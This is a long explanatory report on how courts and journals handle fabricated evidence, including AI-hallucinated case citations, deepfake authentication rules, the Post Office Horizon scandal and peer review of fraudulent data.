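In *Dec v. Mullin*, decided in March 2026, the federal appeals court in Chicago said the opponents' silence about nonexistent cases gave it pause. The lawyer who cited the cases was a former chief federal immigration judge, and she denied using AI. *7th Circ. Scolds Ex-Judge For Citing Fake Cases In Brief* (Bott, 2026) reports that the court found her denial plausible and only admonished her. According to Illinois Lawyer Now, the opponents who missed the errors were lawyers for the Department of Homeland Security. The court presumably did not consider the lapse trivial, since it complained that such violations create "a case within a case", but it did not sanction them.

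The same court raised the matter again in *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, decided in June 2026. About half the cases in the petitioner's brief did not exist or were wrongly labeled as that court's own decisions. The judges fined the petitioner's lawyer $5,000. At the hearing, they also asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed the errors, and indicated that the government could have been more diligent.

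In *Landberg v. City of New York*, a case before a New York appeals court, a woman who had tripped on a loose brick was suing a landowner and the city. Her brief cited at least three apparently fictitious cases and misrepresented ten others. The judges asked both defendants' lawyers why they had not reported the errors. The city's lawyer said she had focused on the part of the brief that concerned the city. One judge told the lawyers that "it was your responsibility also to alert the court", the UIC Law Library reports. With two defendants, each could leave the checking to the other, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

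### How invented cases became part of a court order

*Torres Campos v. Munoz*, the California dispute over a dog, shows how a fabricated citation can pass through several people's hands and what effect forfeiture then has. Joan Pablo Torres Campos and Leslie Ann Munoz ended their domestic partnership in 2022. Two years later, Torres Campos asked a San Diego family court for shared custody of their dog, Kyra. Munoz's cousin, the lawyer Roxanne Chung Bonar, represented her for free.

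Bonar wrote to Torres's lawyer that two decisions, *Marriage of Twigg* and *Marriage of Teegarden*, supported Munoz. The citation for *Twigg* leads to a criminal case. The real *Teegarden* dates from 1986 and concerns financial support for a sick husband, but Bonar cited a decision from 1995. Munoz later said that *Twigg* came from a Reddit article about pet custody that a friend had sent her. The article's author was a blogger, podcaster and animal rescuer.

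Torres's lawyer could have looked up both cases when the letter arrived. She had another chance when Munoz filed a declaration that relied on *Twigg*. Torres's reply disputed Munoz's account of events but did not dispute *Twigg*. In September 2024 a court commissioner, acting as a temporary judge, heard both parties, did not order visits, and told Torres's lawyer to write up the ruling. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* explains that some trial courts commonly ask a party's lawyer to do this. The lawyer's draft cited both invented cases as grounds for ruling against her own client, and the commissioner approved it.

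Torres appealed but filed no opening brief, and the appeals court dismissed his appeal in August 2025. He did not say that the cases were invented until his second attempt to revive the appeal. Bonar called the accusation "entirely unfounded" and blamed his lawyer's "inadequate database searches". She also supplied a fictitious decision date and two more fictitious citations for *Twigg*. The appeals court revived the appeal and told her to produce the decision from an official published volume. She then admitted that it did not exist, and later conceded that AI tools might have supplied some of the false details.

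In March 2026 the appeals court held that the commissioner had abused her discretion by relying on nonexistent cases, but it upheld the order, which favored Bonar's client. Torres had forfeited the objection because his lawyer drafted the order and failed to object. The judges were confident that a timely objection would have prevented the error. They could have overlooked the forfeiture but declined, because that would have excused his lawyer's failure to check what she submitted. They fined Bonar $5,000, payable to the court, and reported her to the state bar.

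Silence alone might not have led to the same result. The court called the circumstances "highly unusual" and gave particular weight to the drafting, which meant that Torres's lawyer had submitted the fakes as well as missed them. The fakes also may not have changed the outcome, because the commissioner separately found that Torres had no substantial relationship with the dog, which he had not visited in the past year. Nobody made a transcript of the hearing, so there is no record of whether she relied on the invented cases when she announced her ruling.

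A Georgia appeals court reached a different result in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), which the California judges cited. The court reversed an order that relied on fake cases because the fake cases made the order defective on its face and prevented proper review on appeal. This approach protects the court's ability to follow the reasoning behind an order, which fake cases impair even when no party objects. Forfeiture gives higher priority to encouraging parties to object in time.

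The difference matters because a fake precedent can mislead people who had no part in the case and no chance to object. The danger in *Torres Campos* is small, since a trial court's order does not bind other courts and the appeals court's published opinion identifies both cases as fictional. But most trial court orders never receive that kind of scrutiny. Bonar's excuse illustrates the risk. She said she had assumed the citations were sound because they appeared in the trial court's official record, where one side had put them and the other had copied them. Mixon warns that fake cases can also enter legal databases and influence later lawyers and judges. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a ruling in which a New York judge, Linda Kevins, pointed to another public harm, damage to the reputation of judges whom the fakes name as authors.

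### What an opponent gains by speaking up

Courts have rewarded several lawyers who themselves found fabricated citations. The table draws mainly on cases collected in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026).

| Case | Who noticed | What the opponent received |
|---|---|---|
| *Noland v. Land of the Free* (California, September 2025) | The court | No fees |
| *Support Community v. MPH* (federal court in California, October 2025) | The plaintiff's lawyer | Fees for later work on the errors |
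| *Montes v. Suns Legacy Partners* (federal court in Arizona, March 2026) | The defendant | Fees for identifying the fakes and seeking sanctions |
| *Williams v. Honl* (Oregon, April 2026) | The respondents to the appeal | Just over $8,000 in fees |
| *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty* (federal court in New York, April 2026) | Two of the defendants | Nothing for a third defendant who joined in afterward |

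In *Jimenez-Fogarty*, two defendants pointed out nonexistent cases in a joint brief, and the court ordered the plaintiff's lawyer to explain them. A third defendant supported sanctions and asked for fees only after that order. Its own earlier brief had not mentioned the fake cases, and nothing showed how many hours, if any, its lawyer had spent on them. Denying fees to a party in that position discourages defendants from waiting for someone else to do the checking and then asking for fees.

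The awards can be large. In one case, the defendants' lawyers flagged 15 references to nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations in the other side's argument. A lawyer on that side tried to cover up the problem by removing the fabrications and refiling the argument. The judge ordered him to pay $80,000 in attorney fees and about $15,000 in fines, the ABA Journal reports.

A successful challenge can also weaken the other side's case. In *Support Community*, the defendant tried to withdraw its motion after the plaintiff's lawyer objected. The judge let the defendant refile it without the invented cases, but not add new authorities or arguments in their place. The Oregon court in *Williams* was more lenient and allowed an amended brief, though if the same lawyer filed it, he had to add a special certification.

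The harshest penalty came in *Flycatcher*, a trademark suit by a toy company against a long list of sellers. Two defendants, Affable and Top Experience, separately asked the judge to dismiss the claims in June 2025. Top's lawyer, Joel MacMull, read Affable's brief and found that it cited at least thirteen cases that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the words it quoted. Two days after the filing, he emailed a list of the errors to Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, and asked him to withdraw the brief. He wrote that Top's lawyers would otherwise be ethically obliged to report the matter.

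Feldman blamed his lack of access to legal databases and asked MacMull to check a new draft. MacMull refused, gave him an extra day, and then wrote to Judge Failla. Feldman's written explanation to her contained another false quotation, which she used a Google search to trace to a law firm's article. In August he filed a proposed reply that cited another nonexistent case, and MacMull caught that too. Failla concluded that warnings had not worked. She struck Affable's motion papers and entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a decision on the merits of its defense. She also allowed MacMull to apply for his fees.

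That application probably led to the award of nearly $39,000 mentioned earlier. Law360 reports that in October 2026 a New York federal judge who had ended a case over AI-generated citations ordered the lawyer to pay the attorneys who uncovered them. These details match *Flycatcher*. The judge noted that the lawyer had given those attorneys the "runaround" when they tried to collect directly.

MacMull's client, Top, was not Affable's opponent in the usual sense, since both companies wanted the claims dismissed. The default judgment went to Flycatcher, the toy company. Top's reward for detecting the fabricated citations was therefore mainly its fees, while Flycatcher gained far more from Top's check.

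Fee awards also fall short as an incentive because they repay a lawyer for the hours spent on a brief with fabricated citations, but not for the hours spent checking sound briefs before finding a bad one. The $8,000 award in *Williams* was based on a detailed billing statement and covered only the respondents' extra work in that case.

Sometimes a private warning is enough. In April 2026, the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner told its opponents at Sullivan & Cromwell about errors in an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case. Sullivan & Cromwell reviewed its work, wrote to the court that its lawyers had not followed the firm's AI policies, listed the errors in that motion and in other filings, and promised a corrected version. This took everyone far less time than *Flycatcher* did. It worked because Sullivan & Cromwell had a reputation to protect and chose to cooperate.

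### How many fakes courts find, and who finds them

Charlotin's database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software company's blog. The total had been 1,455 in mid-May, so it grew by about five cases a day, although a case can enter the database some time after the court decides it. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves.

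Charlotin's database generally includes a case only if a court found, or at least implied, that a party relied on AI-invented material. It omits fakes that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer quietly withdrew before a judge addressed them. If opponents become more vigilant, the count can rise even as lawyers file fewer fakes.

No one appears to have published figures on how often the opponent, rather than the court, finds the fabricated citations. The decisions described here include many of both, but they attracted attention because of what the opponents did or failed to do, so they can't show how often each happens. Judges were still finding fakes on their own in November 2026, when a federal magistrate judge in Delaware issued $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers over AI-generated authorities that the court had discovered, as Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local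 Counsel Spared* reports.

### Should lawyers have to check their opponents?

Wilkinson called it "somewhat of a slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own filings are accurate. He argues that Rule 11 and Rule 3.3 concern what a lawyer signs or tells the court, and should not apply to a lawyer who neither signed the fakes nor presented them to the court. None of the decisions above fined a lawyer merely for missing an opponent's fakes. Judges criticized such lawyers or denied them fees, and in *Torres Campos* the lawyer had put the fakes in a document of her own. But an official rebuke can damage a lawyer's reputation, and forfeiture can cost the client more than a fine would.

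April Dawson, a law school dean who has tracked these decisions, replies that checking is already part of the job. Lawyers owe their clients a vigorous defense, which includes carefully reading the cases the other side cites, and anyone who does this will notice if any do not exist. On this view, the courts are only asking for work that clients have already paid for.

Dawson's argument is strong for cited cases that are central to a dispute, but weaker for the rest. A brief can cite dozens of cases on minor points, and a lawyer who is winning on the main issue has little reason to read them all. A writer on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog mostly by law professors, adds that lawyers may not want to seem to be piling on, or to spend the client's money listing the other side's errors, especially if that requires an extra filing. The writer still sees a benefit in the new decisions, because a lawyer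 can cite them to a judge who might find such a list petty, or to a client who questions the bill.

Much of the disagreement is about how much checking a duty would require. Confirming that a case exists takes little time and catches the most blatant fakes. In *Nuvola*, Judge Miller pointed out that a lawyer can upload an opponent's brief to Westlaw and quickly get a list of its authorities, although she did not regard this as a substitute for an ordinary citation check. Finding a false quotation attributed to a real case takes longer, and most of the fakes in *Noland* were of that kind. Software can also introduce errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which AI legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent. A duty to verify every quotation and proposition, rather than just look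 up each case, could double the work on a brief.

A broad duty to verify an opponent's citations might also make submitters less careful. A lawyer who knows that the other side must check every citation has less reason to pay for the same check. Feldman, for example, asked MacMull to check his revised brief and criticized MacMull for refusing. The duty also moves the cost of checking from the client whose lawyer used the chatbot to the other side's client. A fee award can move it back, but only if the court grants one and the lawyer who used the chatbot pays it.

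Clients on either side can lose because of their lawyers' conduct. Torres lost his objection because of his lawyer's mistakes, and Affable lost its defense because of Feldman's. Failla relied on a Supreme Court rule that a lawyer's acts bind the client. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable's remedy would now be to sue Feldman for malpractice. The *Noland* court took more care to separate the client from the lawyer, and considered the leasing agent's appeal on the merits because nothing indicated that she knew about the fabrications.

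A duty to check could be harder to meet for people without lawyers, who may not have access to the commercial databases that judges mention when they describe checking as easy. Even some lawyers lack access. Bonar had no paid research subscription, and Feldman complained about the "walled garden[s] of Westlaw or Lexis". Free Law Project, the nonprofit that published Hicks's guide, offers free tools for checking citations against real court records, which would help a self-represented person who knows to use them. Opponents of self-represented people face most of the known fakes, and a fee award is worth little against someone who cannot pay it.

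### New rules in the United States and the approach in England

So far, formal rules have focused mainly on the people who submit or adopt citations. Since 2023, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, a federal judge in California, has required the lead trial lawyer to certify that they have personally verified any AI-generated content in a filing. The UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one southern state's court rules that requires filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". California's state bar took comments until May 2026 on AI-related amendments to its conduct rules, and the state legislature was considering a bill on lawyers' and arbitrators' use of generative AI.

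To address a gap that these measures can leave, the *Torres Campos* court asked California's judicial authorities to consider guidelines for verifying citations, particularly in orders that a party drafts for a judge to sign. A week later it added a note about a standard, in force since September 2025, that says judges should take reasonable steps to verify AI-generated material. The standard appears to apply only when judges or their staff use AI. The commissioner had not used AI, and the fake citations reached her through a lawyer's draft, so the court wrote that judges should also verify the citations in such drafts.

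England also places the main duty on the lawyer who cites the case. In the leading decision, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (June 2025), the High Court considered two cases with fake citations together. In one, a barrister acting against a London council had cited five nonexistent cases, and the council's lawyers had noticed. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. It warned that violations could lead to referral to a professional regulator, contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, a police investigation. It also called on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to prevent fakes. The ruling did not impose a similar duty on opponents, but English courts can reward them through legal costs. The loser of a civil case normally pays much of the winner's costs, and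 a court can order a lawyer to pay costs wasted by their own improper conduct.

Fabricated citations have continued despite the warnings. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), kept by a barrister, reached 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases in October 2026. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). That count includes problems other than fake citations, and it covers only published judgments. As in the United States, most of the errors come from people representing themselves, often in employment tribunals, but lawyers have made them too. Two High Court judges called a senior crown prosecutor's explanation for citing an invented case "unsatisfactory",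 according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

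## False evidence in court: the means an opponent has to expose it

Most security footage, company ledgers and testimony about private conversations can't be checked against a public record the way a cited case can. Courts give the opponent several ways to test such evidence, but most work well only if the opponent already has some proof of what happened.

### Authentication and disclosure

A party that offers an exhibit must first *authenticate* it, or show that it is what the party says it is. The standard is low. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the item genuine, and the jury decides whether it is. In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a defendant said that a recorded phone call was a *deepfake*, a realistic fake made with AI. After a hearing, a federal court in Virginia accepted the recording because a witness knew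 the defendant's voice. Daniel Capra, reporter for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, objected in a 2026 memo to the committee that deepfakes can fool people who know a voice well. Authentication can keep out an exhibit that nobody can vouch for, but it rarely stops a fake that a witness sincerely believes is genuine.

Before a civil trial, each side can demand relevant files from the other. This *disclosure*, or discovery, can produce the original of an edited recording or an email about how someone edited it. But the party that holds the files also searches them, and a party willing to fabricate evidence may be willing to hide the proof. Criminal defendants usually have narrower rights to demand material. In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), a defendant who believed that wiretap recordings were fabricated asked to inspect the original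 recording equipment. The judge refused because the government would be able to authenticate the recordings and the defendant could take his arguments to the jury, though he would have to do so without the inspection that might have supported them. Cen and colleagues add that in disputes about AI systems, the developer may have updated or retired the relevant model before anyone gets access.

### Cross-examination, experts and perjury

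A lawyer can cross-examine the other side's witness to reveal a contradiction, a motive to lie or a gap in what the witness saw. Cross-examination works best when the lawyer has a document that the witness must explain, so it is weaker when the other side fails to disclose documents. It also does little against a witness who believes a fake is genuine.

Lawyers can't cross-examine software. In its May report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) discussed a draft Rule 707 meant to address part of this problem. A party offering AI output without an expert witness would have to meet the reliability standards that apply to experts, and would ordinarily need an expert anyway to explain how the system produced the output. The committee postponed its decision.

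A party can hire an expert to examine a suspicious exhibit, if it can afford one. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man suing a casino after a fight with its security guards claimed that someone had inserted speech into the footage, and pointed to a jolt of 2.44 seconds. A police systems administrator and the casino's forensic analyst both vouched for the files, and he had no expert to answer them. The judge watched the footage and found no sign of alteration. The man's suspicion was probably wrong, but someone with a well-founded suspicion and no expert could have lost the same way.

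An expert's independence also matters. A California court refused to give a defendant the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA program, partly because published studies had already validated it. A New Jersey court considering the same program noted that its developer had written six of the seven studies, as Cen and colleagues report.

Lying under oath is punishable by up to five years in prison under the main federal statute. The threat may deter some lies, but the opponent cannot bring the charge, and a prosecutor has to prove that the witness knew the statement was false. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film executive whether he had ever had Swiss bank accounts. He truthfully replied that his company had once had one, but did not mention his own. The Supreme Court held that this was not perjury because the questioner should have pressed him for a direct answer.

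### Who must prove that a video is real

If a party could force a hearing just by calling a video fake, anyone facing damaging footage would do so. Lawyers use the term *liar's dividend* for the benefit a dishonest party gets from general doubt about recordings. But if courts require strong evidence before they hear a challenge, they admit fakes that an opponent suspects but cannot disprove.

The highest courts of two states have recently struck this balance differently. In Iowa, a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept, and recognized her bedroom, her clothes and the tattoo on the man's hand. The police never found the device that recorded it. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) explains that the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction because the defense had cited well-known deepfakes but no evidence that anyone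 had altered this video. New York's highest court was more suspicious in *Matter of M.S.*, a family case involving videos of apparent child abuse. In February 2026 it ruled 4–3 that the party offering the videos had not authenticated them. The videos showed real furniture from the room, but the majority reasoned that deepfakes often build on real footage. The dissenters objected that a party could now claim a video was a deepfake without any support and leave the other side to disprove it.

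Under the federal committee's draft Rule 901(c), a party who says that generative AI fabricated an item must present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". If the challenger does so, the party offering the item must show that it is "more likely than not authentic" before the court may admit it. This second standard is higher than the usual one, and testimony from a witness who recognizes a face or voice would not ordinarily meet it. The challenger must also give reasonable notice before trial, unless the court orders otherwise.

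The first step is difficult because the evidence of fabrication may be in the submitter's files. Capra has proposed a list of facts that could support a challenge, including odd metadata (the data a device stores about a file), inconsistent timestamps and gaps in the record of who held the file. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, counts eight items on the list and notes that at most two concern what a person can see or hear in the recording. One item would partly address the problem by making a submitter's failure to produce the original file a ground for suspicion.

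The committee has not approved the rule. In May 2026 it decided that an amendment was not yet warranted, though it wanted a draft ready in case deepfakes became common. It relied partly on a survey in which only 15 of 931 federal judges said that a litigant had challenged evidence as a deepfake. Five of those 15 wanted a new rule, compared with 55 percent of the judges who had never seen such a challenge.

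The survey could not count fakes that nobody challenged, but one judge mentioned a Texas case in which an informant gave the government false audiovisual evidence and an innocent person was indicted. The government later dropped the charges without explanation. The details came out in open court only in January 2026, when the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI produced the recording.

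The committee returned to the question on 15 October 2026. According to Brinsa, a policy lawyer from OpenAI told it that she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) describes a forthcoming article on a similar concern, that the evidence rules assume people can tell real media from synthetic. The draft was still unapproved after the meeting, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. Even if the committee had released the draft for comment in May, the draft could not have taken effect before December 2028.

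In new guidance, the Canadian Judicial Council tells judges neither to accept a claim that evidence is fake merely because the technology exists nor to dismiss it without consideration (Lee, 2026, *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*). Ontario is drafting civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

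Louisiana instead puts a duty on the submitter's lawyer. The Louisiana Legislature's *HB No. 178* requires lawyers to use "reasonable diligence to verify the authenticity of evidence" before offering it. Lawyers violate the law if they offer evidence they knew, or should have known, was false or artificially manipulated without disclosing this. The law took effect on 1 August 2025, according to the bill history in the Louisiana Legislature's *HB178* (2025). The duty applies even if the opponent suspects nothing, but the law does little about people who represent themselves.

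*Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield* (2025) involved two such people. They asked a California court for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, and supported the request with video testimonials. Judge Victoria Kolakowski became suspicious while reviewing the exhibits herself. Austin's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* quotes her list of nine exhibits that AI might have created or altered. One witness appeared in a video that looked genuine and in two others where she had little facial expression, the footage looped and her mouth did not match her words. At a hearing in June, one plaintiff said that some of the people in the exhibits were dead or that she could not reach them. EDRM reports that this made the judge more suspicious. One video's metadata also raised doubts because it listed an iPhone 6 as the camera, while the plaintiffs' account depended on features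 that only much newer phones had.

Judge Kolakowski found that two videos were deepfakes and ended the plaintiffs' case. She remained suspicious of other exhibits but wrote that the court lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to test them. Capra called the fake "one of the worst deepfakes ever", so Kolakowski's success is weak evidence that a judge could detect a good one.

### The Post Office Horizon case

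The British Post Office scandal shows what can happen when the law presumes that one side's records are sound and the other side cannot inspect them. From 1999, the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in branches run by self-employed subpostmasters. Bugs in Horizon could make money appear to be missing. The Post Office treated the shortfalls as real, demanded repayment and, in England and Wales, brought many of the prosecutions itself. The public inquiry's first report, in July 2025, estimated that about 1,000 people were convicted across the United Kingdom and found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

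English law once required a party relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, considered this burdensome and recommended repeal, which took effect in April 2000. Courts then went back to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The presumption was a reasonable way to avoid pointless disputes over simple devices, but a large accounting network can fail in one branch on one day and work everywhere else.

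A subpostmaster who disputed a shortfall needed evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu held the error logs and detailed transaction data. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in 2010 accused of stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more records, and her expert suggested possible faults but had too little data to establish one. A Fujitsu engineer defended the system in court. The jury convicted Misra, and she went to prison while pregnant. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that the engineer had known of bugs and had not disclosed them.

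Many other subpostmasters pleaded guilty, often to false accounting in the hope of avoiding a theft charge, so no court tested the evidence against them. Lee Castleton fought a civil claim over a shortfall of about £26,000. He represented himself, could not prove that Horizon was at fault, and in 2007 became liable for about £321,000 in legal costs on top of the shortfall.

The fault could be proved only when 555 claimants sued together and obtained Fujitsu's records, including a log of known errors that the Post Office had at first resisted disclosing. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs could have caused shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch data remotely. The Post Office settled for about £58 million, most of which went to lawyers and funders. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It found that the Post Office had effectively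 tried to reverse the burden of proof by insisting that Horizon was reliable. An act of Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions in 2024.

The presumption was only part of the cause. The Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and it already had a legal duty to disclose material that could help the defense. But the presumption made breaches of that duty more damaging, because courts could presume the records were sound when the Post Office didn't disclose the bugs.

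In 2020 a group of lawyers and computer scientists led by the barrister Paul Marshall proposed a two-stage alternative to the presumption that computers work correctly. A party relying on software would first disclose its known errors and how the operator managed them. If those records raised doubts, the party would have to prove that the system was reliable. The presumption was still in force from January to April 2025, when the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on changing it. The ministry focused mainly on complex software and proposed to exclude routine material such as text messages and breathalyzer readings.

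Under draft Rule 901(c), unlike the Horizon presumption, a challenger with some evidence of fabrication can shift the burden to the submitter. Challengers could still be unable to get that evidence, as under the Horizon presumption, if courts apply the initial requirement strictly and don't give them access to original files.

### When prosecutors must correct their own evidence

American criminal law makes prosecutors, as well as the defense, responsible for correcting false testimony they know about. In *Napue v. Illinois* (1959), the main witness in a murder trial told the jury that nobody had promised him anything for testifying. The prosecutor had promised to seek a shorter sentence for him, but did not correct the testimony. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that prosecutors may not use testimony they know to be false, and must correct it even if they did not ask for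 it.

The Supreme Court applied *Napue* in *Glossip v. Oklahoma* in February 2025. Richard Glossip had been convicted of arranging his employer's murder and sentenced to death, mainly because the killer, Justin Sneed, said Glossip had hired him. Sneed testified that he had never seen a psychiatrist and that a jail had given him lithium, a psychiatric drug, after he asked for cold medicine. The prosecutor's notes, which the state released almost two decades after the trial, indicated that she knew a psychiatrist had treated him. Oklahoma's attorney general agreed that the conviction should not stand, and the court ordered a new trial.

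The dissenters argued that the defense already had information about the lithium. The majority answered that the state, not defense counsel, has the duty to correct false testimony. An ordinary litigant who missed the same falsehood might have forfeited the objection. Treating a criminal defendant differently makes sense because prosecutors control much of the evidence and the defendant can lose his liberty or life.

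Prosecutors' duty to correct false testimony covers only testimony they knew or should have known was false, and a defendant needs proof that they did. Glossip got that proof from the prosecution's files, long after two juries had convicted him.

### Reopening a judgment obtained by fraud

Someone who loses a federal civil case and later discovers that the opponent lied can ask the court to reopen the judgment under Rule 60(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, but only within a year of the judgment. After that, the main options are a separate lawsuit to set the judgment aside or a finding of *fraud on the court*, which has no deadline but which judges define narrowly.

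*United States v. Throckmorton* (1878) explains the reluctance. The government tried to undo a decision confirming a California land claim, alleging that the claimant had relied on a backdated document and perjured testimony. The Supreme Court refused. It distinguished fraud that keeps a party from presenting its case, such as a false promise to settle, from false evidence on a point the court has already tried. If losers could reopen a case by alleging perjury, lawsuits might never end. Rule 60(b)(3) drops this distinction for motions made within a year of the judgment, but the distinction can still defeat later lawsuits.

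*Hazel-Atlas Glass Co. v. Hartford-Empire Co.* (1944) was an exception. Hartford wanted a patent on a glassmaking machine, so its lawyers and officials prepared an article praising the machine, had a union leader sign it as the author, and got it published in a trade journal. An appeals court quoted the article in 1932 when it ruled for Hartford, and Hazel-Atlas paid $1 million to settle. Hazel-Atlas had heard at the time that one of Hartford's lawyers might be the real author, but it only got firm proof in 1941, from a government antitrust case. The Supreme Court set the judgment aside anyway, because protecting the integrity of the courts could not "always wait upon the diligence of litigants".

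Since then, judges have usually found fraud on the court only in schemes that involve lawyers or corrupt the court itself. One witness's perjury is generally not enough, although it can mislead a judge as effectively as Hartford's article did.

The UK Supreme Court has been more generous to the deceived party. In *Takhar v Gracefield Developments* (2019), a woman had lost a property dispute partly because of an agreement that appeared to carry her signature. A handwriting expert later found evidence that someone had copied the signature from another document. The court let her sue to set aside the judgment without having to prove that reasonable diligence would not have uncovered the fraud earlier. The judges saw no reason why someone who had obtained a judgment by fraud should be able to rely on the victim's lack of care.

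### What exonerations reveal about missed lies

Since 1989, courts and officials in the United States have cleared more than 3,600 people after a conviction, according to the National Registry of Exonerations. They lost an average of about nine years each. Perjury or a false accusation contributed to more than 60 percent of the cases. The defendants in those cases had a strong incentive to expose the lies, and many had a lawyer to cross-examine the witnesses, but they were still convicted.

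The registry does not show how often trials catch a lie, because it leaves out defendants who were acquitted by a jury and innocent people who have not been cleared. It also covers mainly serious crimes such as murder, where lawyers and volunteers are most likely to keep investigating. Its 2020 study of government misconduct gives one reason cross-examination failed. In 44 percent of the first 2,400 exonerations, police, prosecutors or other officials had concealed evidence that favored the defendant.

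## Peer review: checking without a duty to look for fabrication

Academic journals rely on challengers who have much less at stake than a criminal defendant. Before accepting a paper, an editor sends it to a few researchers in the same field, known as *peer reviewers*, who criticize it and recommend whether to publish. They usually work without pay, and few of them lose anything if an invented result gets through. If no reviewer objects to the evidence, the editor generally assumes it is genuine. But objections aren't forfeited if no one raises them during review. Anyone can object years later, and the journal can then correct the paper or *retract* it (declare it unreliable).

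### What reviewers do and what they see

Reviewers mainly judge whether a study is original, sound and clearly explained. Much AI research is published at conferences instead of in journals, and NeurIPS is one of the largest conferences. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers to focus on scientific content and clarity. It encourages authors to upload their code and data but does not require reviewers to look at them. Authors are responsible for everything in the paper, including the references.

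Reviewers in other fields seldom receive the data or code behind an analysis and would not have time to check it anyway, as *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, a 2008 article on errors in epidemiology, points out. Even a paper's authors may not have seen the data. In 2020, journals retracted two COVID-19 papers because only one of their authors had access to the patient records, held by the company Surgisphere. Most reviewers also work without training, and most journals do not explain what they expect from them, according to *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*.

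Melinda Baldwin, a historian of science, told The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, that most reviewers start by assuming that the authors are honest. Reviewers who become suspicious can accuse the authors in their report, speak privately to the editor, or recommend rejection without mentioning fraud. Because the editor knows who wrote the report, a junior scientist may worry about seeming petty or malicious. Keeping quiet is safest for the reviewer, but the authors can then send the same paper to another journal.

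Baldwin could not think of a documented case in which reviewers uncovered fraud before publication. Several readers replied that they had seen it happen. One was an editor who had to persuade reviewers to describe what looked wrong without accusing anyone. Journals keep such cases confidential, so nobody knows how common they are.

### From the reviewer to the editor to the university

The Committee on Publication Ethics advises journals on handling misconduct. *What to do if you suspect fabricated data* (Wager, 2006) sets out the steps for when a reviewer raises the suspicion. The editor thanks the reviewer, asks for evidence and may seek a second opinion. The editor then explains the concerns to the author without accusing them. If the author's answer is satisfactory, the editor apologizes and the review continues. If not, the editor asks the author's university to investigate, and can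 turn to a regulator if the university does not respond.

COPE warns editors that "peer review often does not detect misconduct". It also tells them that in most cases they should not investigate on their own, with an exception for incontrovertible evidence, such as a manipulated image found by screening.

Nobody except the author has both the duty and the means to make sure the data are real. Reviewers may report a suspicion, but they have no duty to look for signs of fabrication and rarely see the raw data. Editors have to act on a suspicion and can request data, but COPE wants someone else to investigate. A university can demand laboratory notebooks and computer files, but it usually waits for a complaint, and a finding of fraud would embarrass it.

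*Experience With Communications to Medical Journals Requesting Investigation Into Published Articles* describes what happened when Mol, Thornton and Li reported their suspicions about 546 published articles, most of them randomized trials, to 74 journals between March 2017 and May 2022. They summarized why they suspected each article, suggested that the editor request the original data, and offered to help examine it. By June 2022 the journals had finished investigating 55 of the articles, or 10 percent. Of these investigations, 47 ended in a retraction or an expression of concern, a public warning that an article may be unreliable. In the other eight, the editors said there was too little evidence of wrongdoing.

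The 10 percent figure makes the journals look slower than they were, because almost half of the complaints dated from 2022. Even so, one journal did not examine the available data itself but relied on an expert whom the author had chosen. Only five editors shared data with Mol and colleagues, and 14 of the 18 datasets they supplied showed signs of possible fabrication, mostly repeated strings of numbers.

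### Experiments with planted errors

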